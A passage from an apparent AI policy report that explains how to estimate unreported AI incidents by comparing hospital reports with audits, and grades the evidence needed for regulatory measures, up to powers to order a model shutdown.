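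The estimate can reverse a comparison between countries. Suppose a second country receives 20 reports, and the overlap with its auditors' list suggests that hospitals reported 5% of incidents. That country would have had about 400 incidents, twice as many as the first, even though it received a third as many reports.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other incident to be on the second. If they aren't independent, the estimate can change even if the true number stays at 200. If auditors visit hospitals because those hospitals filed reports, the overlap might rise from 12 to 24, and the estimate would fall to 100. If staff who have spoken to an auditor don't bother to file a report, the overlap might fall to 6, and the estimate would rise to 400.

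Some incidents may also be invisible to both sources. Suppose that, besides the 200, there were 300 cases in which the AI gave wrong but believable advice and neither staff nor auditors noticed. The two lists would still contain 60 and 40 incidents, with 12 on both, so the estimate would still be 200 when the true total was 500, and nobody could detect the error from the lists alone.

Theodoro found the same problem when testing a related method on logs of AI agents' actions. Under good conditions, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 test runs, not counting 23 others that had problems with their records. In a simulation where the logs were somewhat more likely to lose the actions that one of the sources couldn't see, the interval was barely wider but contained the true number only 19% of the time. In one set of simulations, matching records by what the agent had done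 instead of by an exact identifier lowered the success rate from about 95% to 40%. Hospitals and auditors should therefore record the same case number for each incident.

The two main public databases of AI incidents can't serve as the two lists because both collect news reports, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. They will probably share the failures that make headlines, and will both miss any that no journalist hears about. Media coverage also favours large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

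California's portal accepts reports from both developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These two sets of reports might make a better pair, although a widely publicised failure would still attract reports from both groups. Outside researchers can't match the reports because the law exempts them from public records requests, but Cal OES could match them and publish the estimate.

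A random audit is the best second source. Because the auditors read records chosen at random, a hospital's decision to report an incident can't affect whether they see it. The audit can also be used to check the estimate from the overlap. If the auditors read one record in five and find 40 incidents, the total is probably about 200, and a very different estimate from the overlap would be a sign that something is wrong. Doctors could catch some of the believable mistakes by redoing part of the work without seeing the AI's answer.

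### Grades of evidence

A government needs less evidence for measures that are easy to drop, as with the thresholds above. This table matches four grades of evidence to the measures each could justify.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Testing methods | Duties on users | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Arguments, simulations or expert opinion favour the measure | Try the test on a local product | Run a local pilot | Require basic information and incident reports |
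| Workable | Officials and companies have carried it out | Use it alongside existing tests | Adopt a voluntary scheme or a temporary duty | Require outside testing |
| Effective there | A fair comparison found a better outcome | Make it a standard test | Adopt a duty with an end date, if the support factors are present | Require the safeguard that worked |
| Effective elsewhere | Ordinary regulators got similar results in unlike countries | Let approvals depend on it | Make the duty permanent | Make the safeguard permanent |

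Policy simulations belong in the lowest grade, however sophisticated. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a language model to rate fictional scenarios before and after a policy took effect. They state that their method measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and recommend it for choosing which policies to study further. Singapore's Assurance Pilot reached the second grade because it showed that outside firms can test real products.

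Testing methods can reach the upper grades fastest but can also lose them quickly when models change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

Duties on users will usually take longer to evaluate, since this requires observing hospitals or banks for a year or more. A government whose own results are disappointing could narrow the duty instead of keeping it unchanged or repealing it. For example, it could apply the duty only to large hospitals, if it seems to work there, while it collects more evidence about small ones.

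Powers over developers that are meant to prevent a catastrophe may never reach the top grades of evidence, because even ten years without a catastrophe would be little evidence of whether a rule had worked. Governments that insisted on those grades might never adopt such powers. They can instead decide separately whether to hold a power and whether to use it. A government could reasonably enact the authority to order a shutdown on plausible evidence, because an unused power costs little beyond the staff who prepare for an emergency, though it may worry investors. Shutting down a model that millions of people rely on could cost billions, so officials should need much stronger evidence before they do it. That evidence would have to come from the model itself and what it was doing at the time, which a pilot in another country can't provide.
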